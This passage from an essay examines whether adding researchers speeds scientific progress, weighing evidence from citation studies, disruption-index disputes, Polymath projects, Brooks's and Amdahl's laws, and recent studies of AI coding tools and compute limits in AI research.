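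The stronger reply is that although a few scientists do most of the important work, no one knows in advance who they will be. If five of every hundred recruits go on to write the important papers, and no one can tell which five, halving recruitment halves the number of important papers. Stephen Cole himself later found evidence for this. In *Little Science, Big Science Revisited* (1985), he and Gary Meyer followed physicists whom American universities had hired as assistant professors. The number who went on to do well-cited work was roughly proportional to the number hired.

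Cole and Meyer's result also counts against a simple version of the selection argument. If physics departments had been hiring the most able candidates first, larger intakes should have contained a smaller proportion of successful physicists. The result suggests that a single field can expand and contract for a while without much change in the quality of its recruits. This doesn't contradict Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute the fall in ability to the growth of the whole graduate population over six decades.

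The Coles' proposal also depends on eminent scientists being able to do as well without their less eminent colleagues. Those colleagues run experiments, review papers and teach the next generation of scientists, and citation counts cannot show what would happen without them.

### What happens when researchers arrive or leave suddenly

One better test comes from the collapse of the Soviet Union, which led more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians to emigrate, over 300 of them to the United States. Soviet and American mathematicians had worked in relative isolation from each other and specialised in different areas, so George Borjas and Kirk Doran could compare Americans whose work overlapped heavily with Soviet mathematics to those whose work barely did. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012) reports that after 1992 the first group became less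 productive than the second. Its members were more likely to move to lower-ranked universities or stop publishing, and less likely to write exceptionally influential papers. The immigrants' own papers roughly made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that they greatly increased the total.

This result mostly concerns competition for posts. University posts and journal space did not grow to match the number of mathematicians, so the immigrants and the Americans competed for the same places. An American who lost a research post to a better Soviet mathematician would have published less even if their ideas had never overlapped. The result is a warning to anyone who trains researchers without paying for jobs, but it doesn't prove that adding excellent researchers achieves nothing, and it is little evidence of what would have happened if American universities had created 300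 new posts.

Fabian Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) examines how suddenly losing colleagues affected scientists' productivity. In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome academics from German universities, including about 18% of mathematicians and more than a tenth of physicists and chemists. Some departments lost many people and others lost none, for reasons unrelated to how promising their research was. Waldinger compared the scientists who stayed in each kind of department and found no sign that losing colleagues, even outstanding ones, made them less productive.

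Established scientists apparently gained little from having good colleagues in their department, but students gained a great deal from good teachers. In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger estimated that studying in a mathematics department one standard deviation better raised a PhD student's chance of publishing their dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, and their chance of becoming a full professor by 10. An able researcher may therefore contribute more than their own output, but some of that contribution will appear years later in their students' work.

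Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang looked at a different kind of tie in *Superstar Extinction* (2010). They identified 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly, and followed the people who had written papers with them. Adjusted for quality, the collaborators' rate of publication fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover. If the stars had mainly helped by providing personal contacts or a well-equipped laboratory, the loss should have been greatest among people in the same place or the same social circle. How similar a collaborator's topic had been to the star's mattered more. This suggests that the collaborators had lost a source of ideas. (Deaths of stars also made room for outsiders, which bears on how a large field treats new ideas.)

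An effect of 5% to 8% is modest for one collaborator, but a star may have dozens of them, so counting only the star's own papers would understate what the star contributes. In the Soviet case, counting only the immigrants' papers would overstate their contribution, because it would ignore the papers that displaced Americans no longer wrote.

### Can anyone identify able researchers in advance?

If funders could identify the most able people, a field could grow by hiring only them. The best evidence that this is partly possible comes from economics. *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?*, a study of applicants to MIT's PhD programme, reports that the admissions committee's rankings predicted long-run research success remarkably well. According to Hamilton College, a study by Wayne Grove and Stephen Wu found that applicants' quantitative test scores and the prestige of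 their reference writers strongly predicted research productivity, but the prestige of their undergraduate institution did not.

Training explains some of what looks like ability. In the study of MIT applicants, graduates of eight elite schools produced 60% to 75% more publications, adjusted for impact, than comparable graduates of other American programmes. An organisation that hired only from those schools would get more productive researchers, but it would miss people who could have done as well with the same education.

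Funders can also wait and see who does well. *Publish or Perish* (2023), a study of 5.6 million biomedical articles, found that more able authors have longer publishing careers, so many of the weaker researchers in an older group have already left. But it also found that the quality of a researcher's work declines steadily over their career, so researchers may have already done their best work by the time they have proved their ability.

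Scientific institutions already try to give more resources to better researchers. Myers and Tham note that this sometimes fails, because some researchers miss out for reasons that plausibly have nothing to do with their productivity, and that economists have struggled to measure how much knowledge is lost as a result. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* tries to estimate this loss by asking researchers what they would give up for more funding or research time. Someone who would sacrifice a lot of salary for a larger research budget presumably expects to do a lot with it. The answers imply that productivity is extremely unequal, that dividing the existing budget better could be worth billions of dollars, and that better ways of finding talented scientists would also bring large gains. However, this method measures how productive researchers believe they are, and some will be wrong.

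All of these studies concern established fields, where selectors can look at test scores, references and the careers of earlier recruits. A new field has few experts to write references and no former students whose careers show which qualities matter. Its selectors may reliably find people who would do well in economics or biomedicine but not know whether they will be good at the new problem. They would then have to hire more people than they expect to succeed and see who does well.

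## What happens to new ideas when a field grows large

Even capable new researchers will not speed up a field if nobody notices their ideas. As a field grows, its researchers have more papers to read but no more time to read them. Chu and Evans (2021) argue in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* that a field can therefore grow so large that its central ideas stop changing.

New ideas may struggle in a large field because readers and reviewers have too many new papers to judge each on its merits. Instead, they ask how a paper relates to famous works they already know. An idea that fits none of those works is harder to publish and less likely to be read. Authors respond by presenting their work as an extension of something well known, so each new paper adds citations to works that are already famous.

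The other reason concerns how ideas spread. In a small field, a few people read a new paper and cite it, their readers find it through those citations, and over some years it becomes widely known. When many new ideas arrive at once, they compete for the same readers, and none becomes widely known. Chu and Evans compare this to a sandpile. When grains fall one at a time, a single grain occasionally sets off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when the sand pours down, many small slides interfere with each other and none spreads.

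### The evidence from citations

Chu and Evans tested their theory on 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers, published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects. They measured the size of a field by the number of papers it published in a year, not by its number of researchers. Attention became more concentrated as fields grew. Electrical and electronic engineering is one of their largest subjects:

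| Papers published that year | Citations to the top 0.1% of papers | Citations to the top 1% | Citations to the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The most-cited papers also changed more slowly in larger fields. Chu and Evans ranked the 50 most-cited papers in each field and compared the ranking with the next year's. The correlation between the two was about 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in a field with 100,000. In the largest fields, the most-cited papers received as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1% received about 17% fewer.

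New papers in large fields were less likely to become one of the top 0.1% most-cited papers, and those that did got there faster. It typically took nine years in a field with 1,000 papers a year, but less than one year in a field with 100,000. Chu and Evans conclude that readers no longer discover papers gradually in large fields, so a paper there becomes famous almost immediately or never.

Chance probably explains part of the difference in rankings. If two papers in a small field would normally get 10 and 12 citations a year, luck will reverse their order in roughly a third of years, but it will almost never do so for two papers in a large field that would normally get 1,000 and 1,200. Rankings would therefore be more stable in large fields even if their readers were just as open to new ideas. But chance doesn't explain why the top papers' share of all citations grows.

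Chu and Evans discuss another problem in their appendix, *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, which is that fields age as they grow. A young field may try many approaches, find a good one and then grow because of it, in which case the settled canon would have caused the growth. When they adjusted for the calendar year and for fixed differences between subjects, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation between successive rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The unadjusted figures imply a rise of about 0.25 for the same increase, so only a little over a third of the apparent effect of size remains. They accept that they cannot rule out other causes.

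The paper's best evidence for the theory comes from following the same authors over time. In electrical engineering, an author's citations were each about two percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 0.1% when the field was ten times larger. The size of the field when an author first published mattered far less. Experienced researchers therefore changed their habits as the field grew, which fits the claim that they had too much to read.

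### Is a stable canon a sign of stagnation?

The most-cited article in molecular biology dates from 1976 and has been cited more than any other in the field every year since 1982. It describes a way to measure the amount of protein in a sample, and biologists cite it because they use the method. Chu and Evans admit that nobody would call the field stagnant.

*It's all too much* (Physics Today, 2021) considers whether methods papers could explain the whole pattern, since a field with more scientists has more users of a standard technique. It rejects this explanation for physics because the most-cited papers in *Applied Physics Letters* are not about methods. One of them helped its author win a Nobel Prize for the blue LED. But this evidence comes from only one journal, and the blue LED paper doesn't suggest stagnation. Physicists may keep citing a paper because it opened up an area in which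 they are still making progress.

Citations show where researchers direct their attention, but not whether a stable canon is sound or exhausted.

### After a leading scientist dies

Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin looked for more direct evidence that established researchers keep new ideas out. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) compares the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose eminent scientists survived. Collaborators of the scientists who died published less in these subfields afterwards, as an earlier study had also found. Other scientists published about 8% more, which made up for the decline within about five years.

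The newcomers were mostly outsiders, not the star's existing rivals. They drew on different earlier work, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Few of the stars had been able to block outsiders by editing journals or awarding grants, so outsiders had apparently stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leader on the leader's own subject. Fewer outsiders entered where the star's collaborators edited journals, awarded grants or formed a close-knit group.

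These deaths were unrelated to how promising the subfields were, so the study provides better evidence of causation than Chu and Evans do. But the subfields were small, which suggests that one dominant person can deter new approaches long before a field has too many papers to read. The study also cannot show how much science gained overall, because the newcomers would presumably have worked on something else if they had not entered these subfields.

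### Are new papers less disruptive?

Much of the debate about new ideas relies on a measure called the disruption index, or CD index. It compares three groups of later papers:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite its references but not the paper. If seven later papers cite only the paper, three cite both and ten cite only its references, the index is (7 − 3)/(7 + 3 + 10), or 0.2. A score near 1 is supposed to mean that the paper made earlier work irrelevant, and a score near −1 that it built on earlier work.

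Chu and Evans found that 8.8% of new papers were highly disruptive in fields with 1,000 papers a year, 3.6% in fields with 10,000 and 0.6% in fields with 100,000. That is about 88, 360 and 600 highly disruptive papers a year, so fields with a hundred times as many papers had about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. In Jones's terms, this is an exponent of about 0.42, close to the estimate of λ for chess software.

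In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk analyzed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and reported that average disruptiveness had fallen in every major field since the mid-twentieth century. They also found that the absolute number of highly disruptive works had stayed roughly constant. If so, decades of growth in the number of researchers barely increased the number of highly disruptive works.

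Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, trace the decline to papers and patents that the databases list without references. B and R are both zero for these entries, so a single citation gives them the maximum score of 1. A bug in the plotting software left 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with that score out of the published histograms, though they were still in the analysis. These entries became rarer over time. When Holst and colleagues removed everything with a score of 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank considerably for patents. They then opened 100 papers and 100 patents listed without references and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have them.

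*Nature* published a version of this criticism on August 12, 2026, together with a reply. VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, says that correcting the errors removes almost all of the decline. The title of the published version says more cautiously that artefacts "can partially drive" the decline.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that Holst and colleagues used a worse database. Of the works in it that Park and colleagues could classify, about 20% were editorials, obituaries, reviews and other material that normally cites nothing. It also included children's picture books. The original study's database contained 48 of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had opened, and it had correctly recorded references for 45 of them. Park and colleagues also ran their critics' regression, which adjusts for works with no references,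 on the original data, and found that disruptiveness still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010.

Park and colleagues note that this decline is about the same size as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, cites the same comparison as evidence that the decline is large. But taken literally, the comparison means that the average paper of 1945 was ahead of the average paper of 2010 by nearly as much as Nobel-winning papers are ahead of ordinary ones. The index probably measures something else in part.

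Longer reference lists are one possible explanation for the decline in the disruption index. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) points out that when a paper has more references, later papers are more likely to cite one of them, which enlarges R and pushes the index towards zero. Reference lists have grown for decades, so the index should fall even if science is no less original. According to The Economist, a later analysis that allowed for this found that disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015. Park and colleagues reply that their regression controls for changes in citation practices and that studies without citation data also find a decline.

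The index may hardly measure originality in some fields. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) describes a study by Newig and colleagues, who argue that a high score in the social sciences usually reflects relabelled ideas, missing citations or subfields that ignore each other.

Data errors probably explain some of the decline, and longer reference lists probably explain more of it. Some of the decline may be real, but the evidence depends too much on the choice of adjustments to show that larger fields produce less original work. The exponent of 0.42 above has the same weakness because it relies on the same index.

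### Small and large teams

A field can add researchers by forming more teams or by enlarging its existing ones. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans applied the disruption index to 65 million papers, patents and software projects, and found that larger teams had lower scores. *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019) summarises the findings by saying that small teams built on older and less popular ideas, while large teams developed recent, prominent ones, often ones that small teams had started. If this is right, a field that grows only by enlarging its teams will get better at developing existing ideas but won't produce many new ones.

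But larger teams also cite more references. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their lists were as short as those of single-author papers. Disruption then rose with team size. However, deleting references itself raises the disruption index, and larger teams' papers lost more of them, so the deletions may have contributed to the rise. Huang and Xie also propose a new index, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. This index distinguishes prize-winning papers from ordinary ones better than the original does, and it also rises with team size.

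In *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) reply that the new index scores development as disruption. Their example is a Nobel-winning paper from 1995 that reported creating a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of matter, from sodium atoms shortly after another group had made one from rubidium. The paper scores −0.55 on the old index, as one would expect for work that extended an existing discovery, but +0.61 on the new one. The new score is high because most of the paper's references were fairly obscure. A famous paper almost automatically scores highly against an obscure reference, because few of the people who cite the famous paper also cite the obscure one. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers with negative scores on the old index, 106 had positive scores on the new one.

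Lin and colleagues then compared papers with equally long reference lists. Teams were still more likely than single authors to produce strongly developmental work, especially teams of ten or more. This supports the half of the 2019 claim about developmental work. But large teams could produce more disruptive papers as well, with fewer in between, and Lin and colleagues do not report the comparison that would rule this out.

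### When sharing results does harm

The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) that a community can go wrong because everyone hears about the same result too quickly. All of the above assumes instead that new ideas suffer because too few people hear about them.

In his model, researchers choose between an established method that works half the time and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each round, they all test the method they currently think is better, share the results with the people they are connected to, and update their beliefs. If the new method works 51% of the time, ten trials will still produce four or fewer successes about 35% of the time. If everyone sees a few such results, they may all return to the old method. Nobody then tests the new one, so nobody discovers the mistake. The opposite mistake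 corrects itself, because people who wrongly prefer the new method keep testing it.

Zollman compared communities in which everyone sees all the results with communities arranged in a ring, where each researcher sees only the results of two neighbours. The ring took longer to agree but agreed on the better method more often, because one researcher's unlucky results did not discourage everyone else. He later used stomach ulcers as an example of how a misleading result can discourage a whole field. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that they do.

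The result depends heavily on the problem being hard. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, 2017) found that the ring's advantage appears only when the community is small, the methods are almost equally good and each round produces little data. If the new method worked 80% of the time, ten trials would produce four successes or fewer less than 1% of the time, and sharing everything would do almost no harm. Zollman found in 2010 that strong initial opinions can have the same benefit as a sparse network, because researchers who hold them keep testing a method after others have given up. Combining the two was harmful because the community then took far too long to agree.

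The model therefore gives no reason to keep a field small, because researchers are less likely to all be unlucky at once when there are more of them. It does suggest that a small community working on a hard problem should want some members to continue with approaches the rest have abandoned.

### The median researcher

In Zollman's model, everyone is equally good at interpreting results. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that the real problem in large fields is that most people interpret results badly. In his view, roughly average researchers determine which ideas spread, because they make up most of the people who cite, teach and repeat them. His example is a field where most people understand statistics poorly. The best researchers may see that a popular study is worthless, but it will spread anyway if it convinces everyone else. He has in mind psychology before its replication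 crisis, in which many celebrated findings could not be reproduced.

Wentworth thinks a little bad research is harmless, but when there is too much of it, good researchers cannot find each other, newcomers learn bad methods, and a funder who consults a random expert gets bad advice. He concludes that a small group of unusually competent people can outperform a whole field, though the field may never recognise them. On this view, recruitment can make a field worse by lowering the standard for ideas, even if each recruit does some useful work.

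Critics object that researchers have very unequal influence. A few people run the large laboratories, publish in the leading journals and train many of the students, so a field's standards may be closer to theirs than to the median researcher's. The Coles' finding that even minor physics papers mostly cite a small, eminent group supports this. But average researchers may decide who becomes eminent, by citing and hiring people whose work impresses them. If so, who has influence still depends on the median researcher's judgement, even when only a few people have it.

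A better objection is that average researchers can often recognise good work they could not have done themselves. An average engineer can see whether a rival's aeroplane flies without understanding the calculations behind it. Where success is this easy to see, average researchers copy the best ones, and adding more of them does little harm. Wentworth's claim is plausible mainly in fields where it takes skill to judge whether work has succeeded.

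Psychology's troubles also have explanations that do not involve the median researcher. In 1959 the statistician Theodore Sterling warned that journals were filling up with false positives because they rarely published negative results. Many ordinary researchers knew that their methods were weak but needed publications to keep their jobs. Psychologists also study small effects in noisy data for a public that wants answers. Better recruits might have behaved much the same under those conditions.

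Experimental History's *Science is a strong-link problem* disagrees with Wentworth, arguing that in the long run only the best work matters and bad work does no harm. Science did eventually abandon phlogiston and the luminiferous ether. But bad work can cause a long delay without affecting the final outcome, and that delay matters to someone who needs a solution within ten years.

### Why some large fields keep moving

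Machine learning has advanced very quickly even though the field is enormous and its leading conferences reject about three-quarters of submissions. Park and colleagues argue that science in general has become less disruptive, but they cite studies that found rising disruptiveness in AI. The semiconductor industry kept its growth rate while its research effort rose 18-fold. Psychology was also large, and for years many of its most popular findings were false.

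The main difference seems to be whether a good idea can succeed before the field has accepted it. A better way to train a neural network scores higher on a test that anyone can run, and engineers can test whether a denser chip works. People who have no time to read the paper can still see the result, so neither crowded attention nor poor judgement can hold the idea back for long. Without such a result, researchers first have to persuade reviewers and funders, and all the problems that Chu and Evans and Wentworth describe do more harm.

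The number of independent journals and funders also matters. A large field that divides into subfields, each with its own journals and funders, can give each idea a readership small enough to consider it properly. Dividing the field achieves little if the same few people influence all the journals and grants, as critics say happened in Alzheimer's research. Chu and Evans suggest that leading journals reserve space for work outside the canon and that universities reward fewer, deeper papers. Both proposals seem sensible, but Chu and Evans's data cannot show whether either would work.

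Chu and Evans found the worst crowding in fields that publish tens of thousands of papers a year. Researchers in a field of a few hundred people can still read most of its output, and the field could grow several-fold before it became similarly crowded. Wentworth's problem could arise much sooner, since a few hundred recruits with poor judgement would be enough to outnumber the existing researchers.

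## Work that can be divided and work that must be done in order

In practice, ten researchers need more than a year to solve a problem that would take one researcher ten years. Two of them may do the same work without knowing it, all of them have to spend time explaining their work to each other, and some steps cannot begin until earlier ones are finished.

Duplicated work, time spent coordinating and serial work have different remedies, but people often confuse them because each lowers progress per researcher and so looks like a λ below 1 in Jones's equation. Researchers can avoid duplication by telling each other what they are doing, which takes time. They can reduce that time by dividing the problem into parts that need little discussion. Neither remedy helps with serial work, the steps that researchers must do in order, which goes faster only if someone finds a quicker way to do those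 steps or a way to avoid them.

### The cost of coordination

In the 1960s Fred Brooks managed the development of OS/360, an operating system for IBM computers. When the project fell behind schedule he added programmers, and he later concluded that this had delayed it further. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he proposed what is now called Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

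One reason is that the existing staff have to train the newcomers. Suppose ten programmers have four months of work left, and their manager hires five more. For three months the recruits produce nothing, and each takes up half of a colleague's time. The project will take slightly longer than four months. But if the original ten had 40 months of work left, the same recruits would shorten it to about 28. Brooks's law therefore applies mainly to projects that are nearly finished, and much less to a problem that may stay open for decades.

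Brooks's other reason is that each person has more colleagues to talk to as a team grows. A team of n people has n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 people and 4,950 for 100. If each colleague takes up 1% of a person's time, ten people each lose 9% of their time and together do the work of about nine, while a hundred people each lose 99% and together do the work of one.

The difficulty of coordinating people is a weak reason to keep a field small, even though it is a good reason to keep a team small. Researchers do not all need to talk to each other. If a hundred people formed ten teams of ten, and one member of each team kept in touch with the other teams, there would be 495 pairs of people communicating instead of 4,950. A scientist can also inform thousands of others by publishing a paper. And one mathematician's failed proof does not break anyone else's, while a faulty part of an operating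 system can stop other parts from working. Brooks called his own law an outrageous oversimplification.

### The limit set by serial work

The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that extra processors can only do so much for a program if part of it has to run in order. The same reasoning applies to people:

speed-up = 1/(s + (1−s)/n)

Here n is the number of researchers and s is the share of the work that is serial, meaning it must be done in order, measured by how long it would take one person. If s is 0.2, a job that would take one person ten years contains two years of serial work and eight years of work that researchers can divide.

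| Researchers | Speed-up | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 10 | 3.6 | 2.8 years |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.1 years |
| No limit | 5 | 2 years |

The first nine extra researchers save more than seven years, and the next 90 save less than nine months. The formula also leaves out duplicated work and time spent on coordination, so a real team would be slower.

Jones's equation has no such ceiling if λ stays the same. With λ at 0.5, 10,000 researchers would work a hundred times as fast as one. In Amdahl's formula, the speedup from adding 1% more researchers shrinks as their number grows. With s at 0.2, it is 0.29% when there are ten researchers and 0.04% when there are a hundred. An estimate of λ from a small field could therefore be far too high for a large one.

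Nobody knows s, the fraction of the work that must be done in order, for an unsolved problem. A hundred researchers would work 4.8 times as fast as one if s were 0.2, and 34 times as fast if it were 0.02. People who say that a problem needs serial time, as some do about AI alignment, are claiming that s is large, and they need to say which steps have to wait for which.

### What makes research serial

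Often one result determines what to ask next. A drug company cannot choose the dose for a large trial until a small trial has shown which doses are safe. Preparing for every possible result could save time but quickly becomes expensive. To run three successive yes-or-no experiments at the same time, a laboratory would have to run seven, because it needs a version of each later experiment for every combination of earlier results. For ten, it would have to run 1,023.

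Some experiments also take a fixed time. A trial that measures how many patients survive for five years takes at least five years, however many doctors work on it. Enrolling more patients makes the result more precise but doesn't make it arrive sooner. (A trial that ends after a set number of deaths does finish sooner if it is larger, so even here the design matters.)

The third source is learning. A hundred people cannot learn a subject by reading three pages each of the same textbook, because someone has to understand how the pages fit together. Learning to use a new tool also takes time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. Three months after starting to use AI tools, developers were submitting about 1.5 times as many code changes as before, and after nine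 months about twice as many. Hiring more developers would not have shortened those nine months. However, the AI models also improved over the same period, and the study could not separate the effect of better models from that of experience.

### Mathematics in public

In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether many people could solve a research problem together by each contributing a little in the comments. In the first attempt, Polymath1, participants looked for an elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns patterns that must appear in a high-dimensional version of noughts and crosses. Mathematicians had known since 1991 that the theorem was true, but the only known proof was difficult and used tools from other branches of mathematics. Gowers announced a solution after six weeks, and writing it up took about six months.

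More than 40 people contributed, which is a lot for a mathematics paper but not a crowd. Scientific American's *Project Polymath* called this side of the project a bit of a disappointment, because just six people, all professional mathematicians, did most of the work. In *The Polymath Project* (2011), Justin Cranshaw and Aniket Kittur ranked the project's 1,228 comments by their importance to the final proof. Gowers and Terence Tao wrote the most, but some people who made only a few comments also had a large influence on the proof.

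Later projects had mixed results. Participants describe some of them in *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014), a retrospective published under the group's shared pseudonym.

| Project | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Polymath1 | Elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem | Success in six weeks |
| Polymath4 | Faster way to find large primes without relying on chance | Modest partial result, short of the aim |
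| Polymath5 | Erdős discrepancy problem | No solution, but some arguments that Tao used in 2015 |
| Polymath7 | "Hot spots" conjecture for acute triangles | No solution, but ideas that helped a later paper |
| Polymath8 | Smaller bound on the gaps between primes | Bound reduced from 70,000,000 to 246 |

According to Polymath, the stalled projects started with as much promise and activity as the others, but people lost interest when the first ideas met obstacles that nobody could overcome. Polymath5 shows why more participants might not have helped. Tao's solution combined some of the project's arguments with recent advances in number theory, including a theorem that Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł proved only in 2015. In principle, the volunteers of 2010 could have proved such a theorem themselves, but they had no reason to think they needed it.

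Polymath8 is the best example of dividing work. In May 2013 Yitang Zhang, who had published little in the area for over a decade, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million. Nobody had proved any such limit before. Zhang had not tried to find the smallest number his method could give, and other mathematicians soon noticed that changing one rough estimate in his paper lowered the limit to about 63 million.

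The volunteers then split Zhang's argument into parts and formed five groups. Three improved different components of an estimate of how evenly primes are distributed. The fourth turned the estimate into a number k, and a smaller k meant a smaller gap. The fifth searched for suitable sets of k whole numbers as close together as possible, which gave the new bound. Each group had to wait for a number from the one before it, but all five could improve their methods in the meantime. For several weeks the bound fell daily, and after about three months it reached 4,680.

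Having many participants also exposed duplicated work. One group used functions from physics to find the best value of k their method allowed, and a reader quickly pointed out that other mathematicians had already done the same. But the project also took some effort away from other mathematics, a loss that its results don't show. Tao set aside a long research project as Polymath8 took up more of his time.

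James Maynard and Tao made the next large improvement outside the volunteers' division of labor. In late 2013 they found a much simpler proof, which reduced the bound to 600 (Green, 2014, *Bounded gaps between primes*). Maynard then joined the volunteers, and in about eight months they combined his method with their own results and lowered the bound to 246. Once Zhang and Maynard had each found a method that worked, a group could improve it far faster than one person could. The Polymath projects provide much less evidence that a group can find such a method sooner. The projects were also not a random sample, since Gowers chose the first problem partly because it looked feasible.

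### Speeding up only one stage

AI coding tools offer another way to test Amdahl's reasoning, because they make one stage of a job much faster while people still do more of the work in the other stages. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared more than 100,000 developers with similar developers from a year earlier. Those who used all the available kinds of AI tool wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They saved 180% more commits, or batches of changes, and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more software. On four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

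Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the code review and release preparation that people still have to do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of the other. If both inputs start out equally important, a value of 0.25 means that doubling the AI's output raises the final output by about 21%, and unlimited AI output raises it by only 26%. Amdahl's formula corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, which gives gains of 33% and 100%. Speeding up only one input therefore helped software production even less than Amdahl's formula would suggest. However, the study was not a randomised experiment and mostly covers public code, so the exact figure may not apply elsewhere.

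At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of code changes rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. The company coped by relying on automated review. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from about 39% to 21%. AI-written changes took about 22% longer to go from first draft to completion than other changes of the same size by the same developer.

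A review queue differs from serial work because the company could have shortened it by training more reviewers. But in both cases, adding people to only one stage of a project does little to speed it up. If a field doubles the number of people proposing ideas but keeps the same number of experienced people to check them, it will mostly get a longer queue. The software company avoided a longer queue by checking less. This apparently did little immediate harm, since the proportion of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, but that measure misses slower damage, such as code that becomes difficult to maintain.

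### When equipment is scarce

Researchers can also run short of equipment. In AI, the scarce equipment is the computing power they need to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to the final training of models it released. If AI systems can do researchers' work cheaply, a company may soon have many more ideas than it has the computing power to test.

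How much this matters depends on how well extra thought can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its money as efficiently as possible, the effect of a small increase in any input is proportional to that input's share of the budget. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training models. If that holds for research in general, 1% more researchers with the same computing power would add about 0.33% to the company's research effort. Doubling the researchers would add about 26% if each further 1% had the same effect, and less if the added researchers needed more experiments.

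Researchers might be able to do without more computing power by designing smaller tests or choosing more carefully which to run. Cunningham and colleagues call the existing evidence on this inconclusive. They suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both. Until companies do this, it will remain uncertain whether a shortage of computing power will stop AI research from accelerating.

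They also describe how progress could speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total computing power needed by 45%, and even eliminating it would reduce the total by only half. After that, progress depends on the process that AI has not improved. Amdahl's formula applies here too, with computing power in place of time.

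### How more people can still help

A problem full of serial work can still benefit from having more than a few researchers. Amdahl's formula describes a job whose steps are known in advance, but researchers on an unsolved problem usually don't know which approach will work, and different people can try different ones at the same time.

Suppose there are ten approaches, each of which takes ten years of serial work and has an independent 10% chance of success. One team trying one approach has a 10% chance of solving the problem within ten years. Ten teams each trying a different approach have a 65% chance. To match that, the single team would have to try all ten in turn, which would take a century. Adding teams therefore helps a great deal, but it cannot make any one approach faster, so no number of teams would produce a solution in less than ten years.

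People can also reorganise work so that less of it is serial. Corn breeders waited a year for each generation until they began growing extra generations in warm places over the winter. In Polymath8, participants wrote short programs that turned one group's improved estimate into a new bound, so the later groups no longer had to do this by hand. A common way to divide a large job is to agree on the format of the parts beforehand, as the Human Genome Project did with stretches of DNA.

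Newcomers can start sooner if someone keeps a good summary of what the others have learned. Michael Nielsen's *update on the polymath project* describes a chess game between Garry Kasparov and a large team on the internet. People could join late because they needed to know only the current position, and because one player, Irina Krush, kept a public record of the team's analysis for much of the game. Nielsen hoped that similar summaries would let outsiders contribute to Polymath without reading the whole discussion.

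Software that checks proofs removes another delay, because mathematicians can build on a stranger's result without waiting for an expert to read it. In 2024 Tao started a project to find out which of 4,694 simple algebraic laws imply which others. The question divides into about 22 million smaller ones. Dozens of volunteers, using automated provers, could work on these separately because a computer checked every answer. Tao could divide the work because he knew from the start what all the parts were and what would count as an answer to each. A group still looking for a promising approach cannot divide its work this way because it does not yet know what the parts are.

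## The size of the solution space and the quality of the tests

A problem's solution space is the set of approaches that might solve it. Most of them will fail, and a group that does not know which will work has to search.

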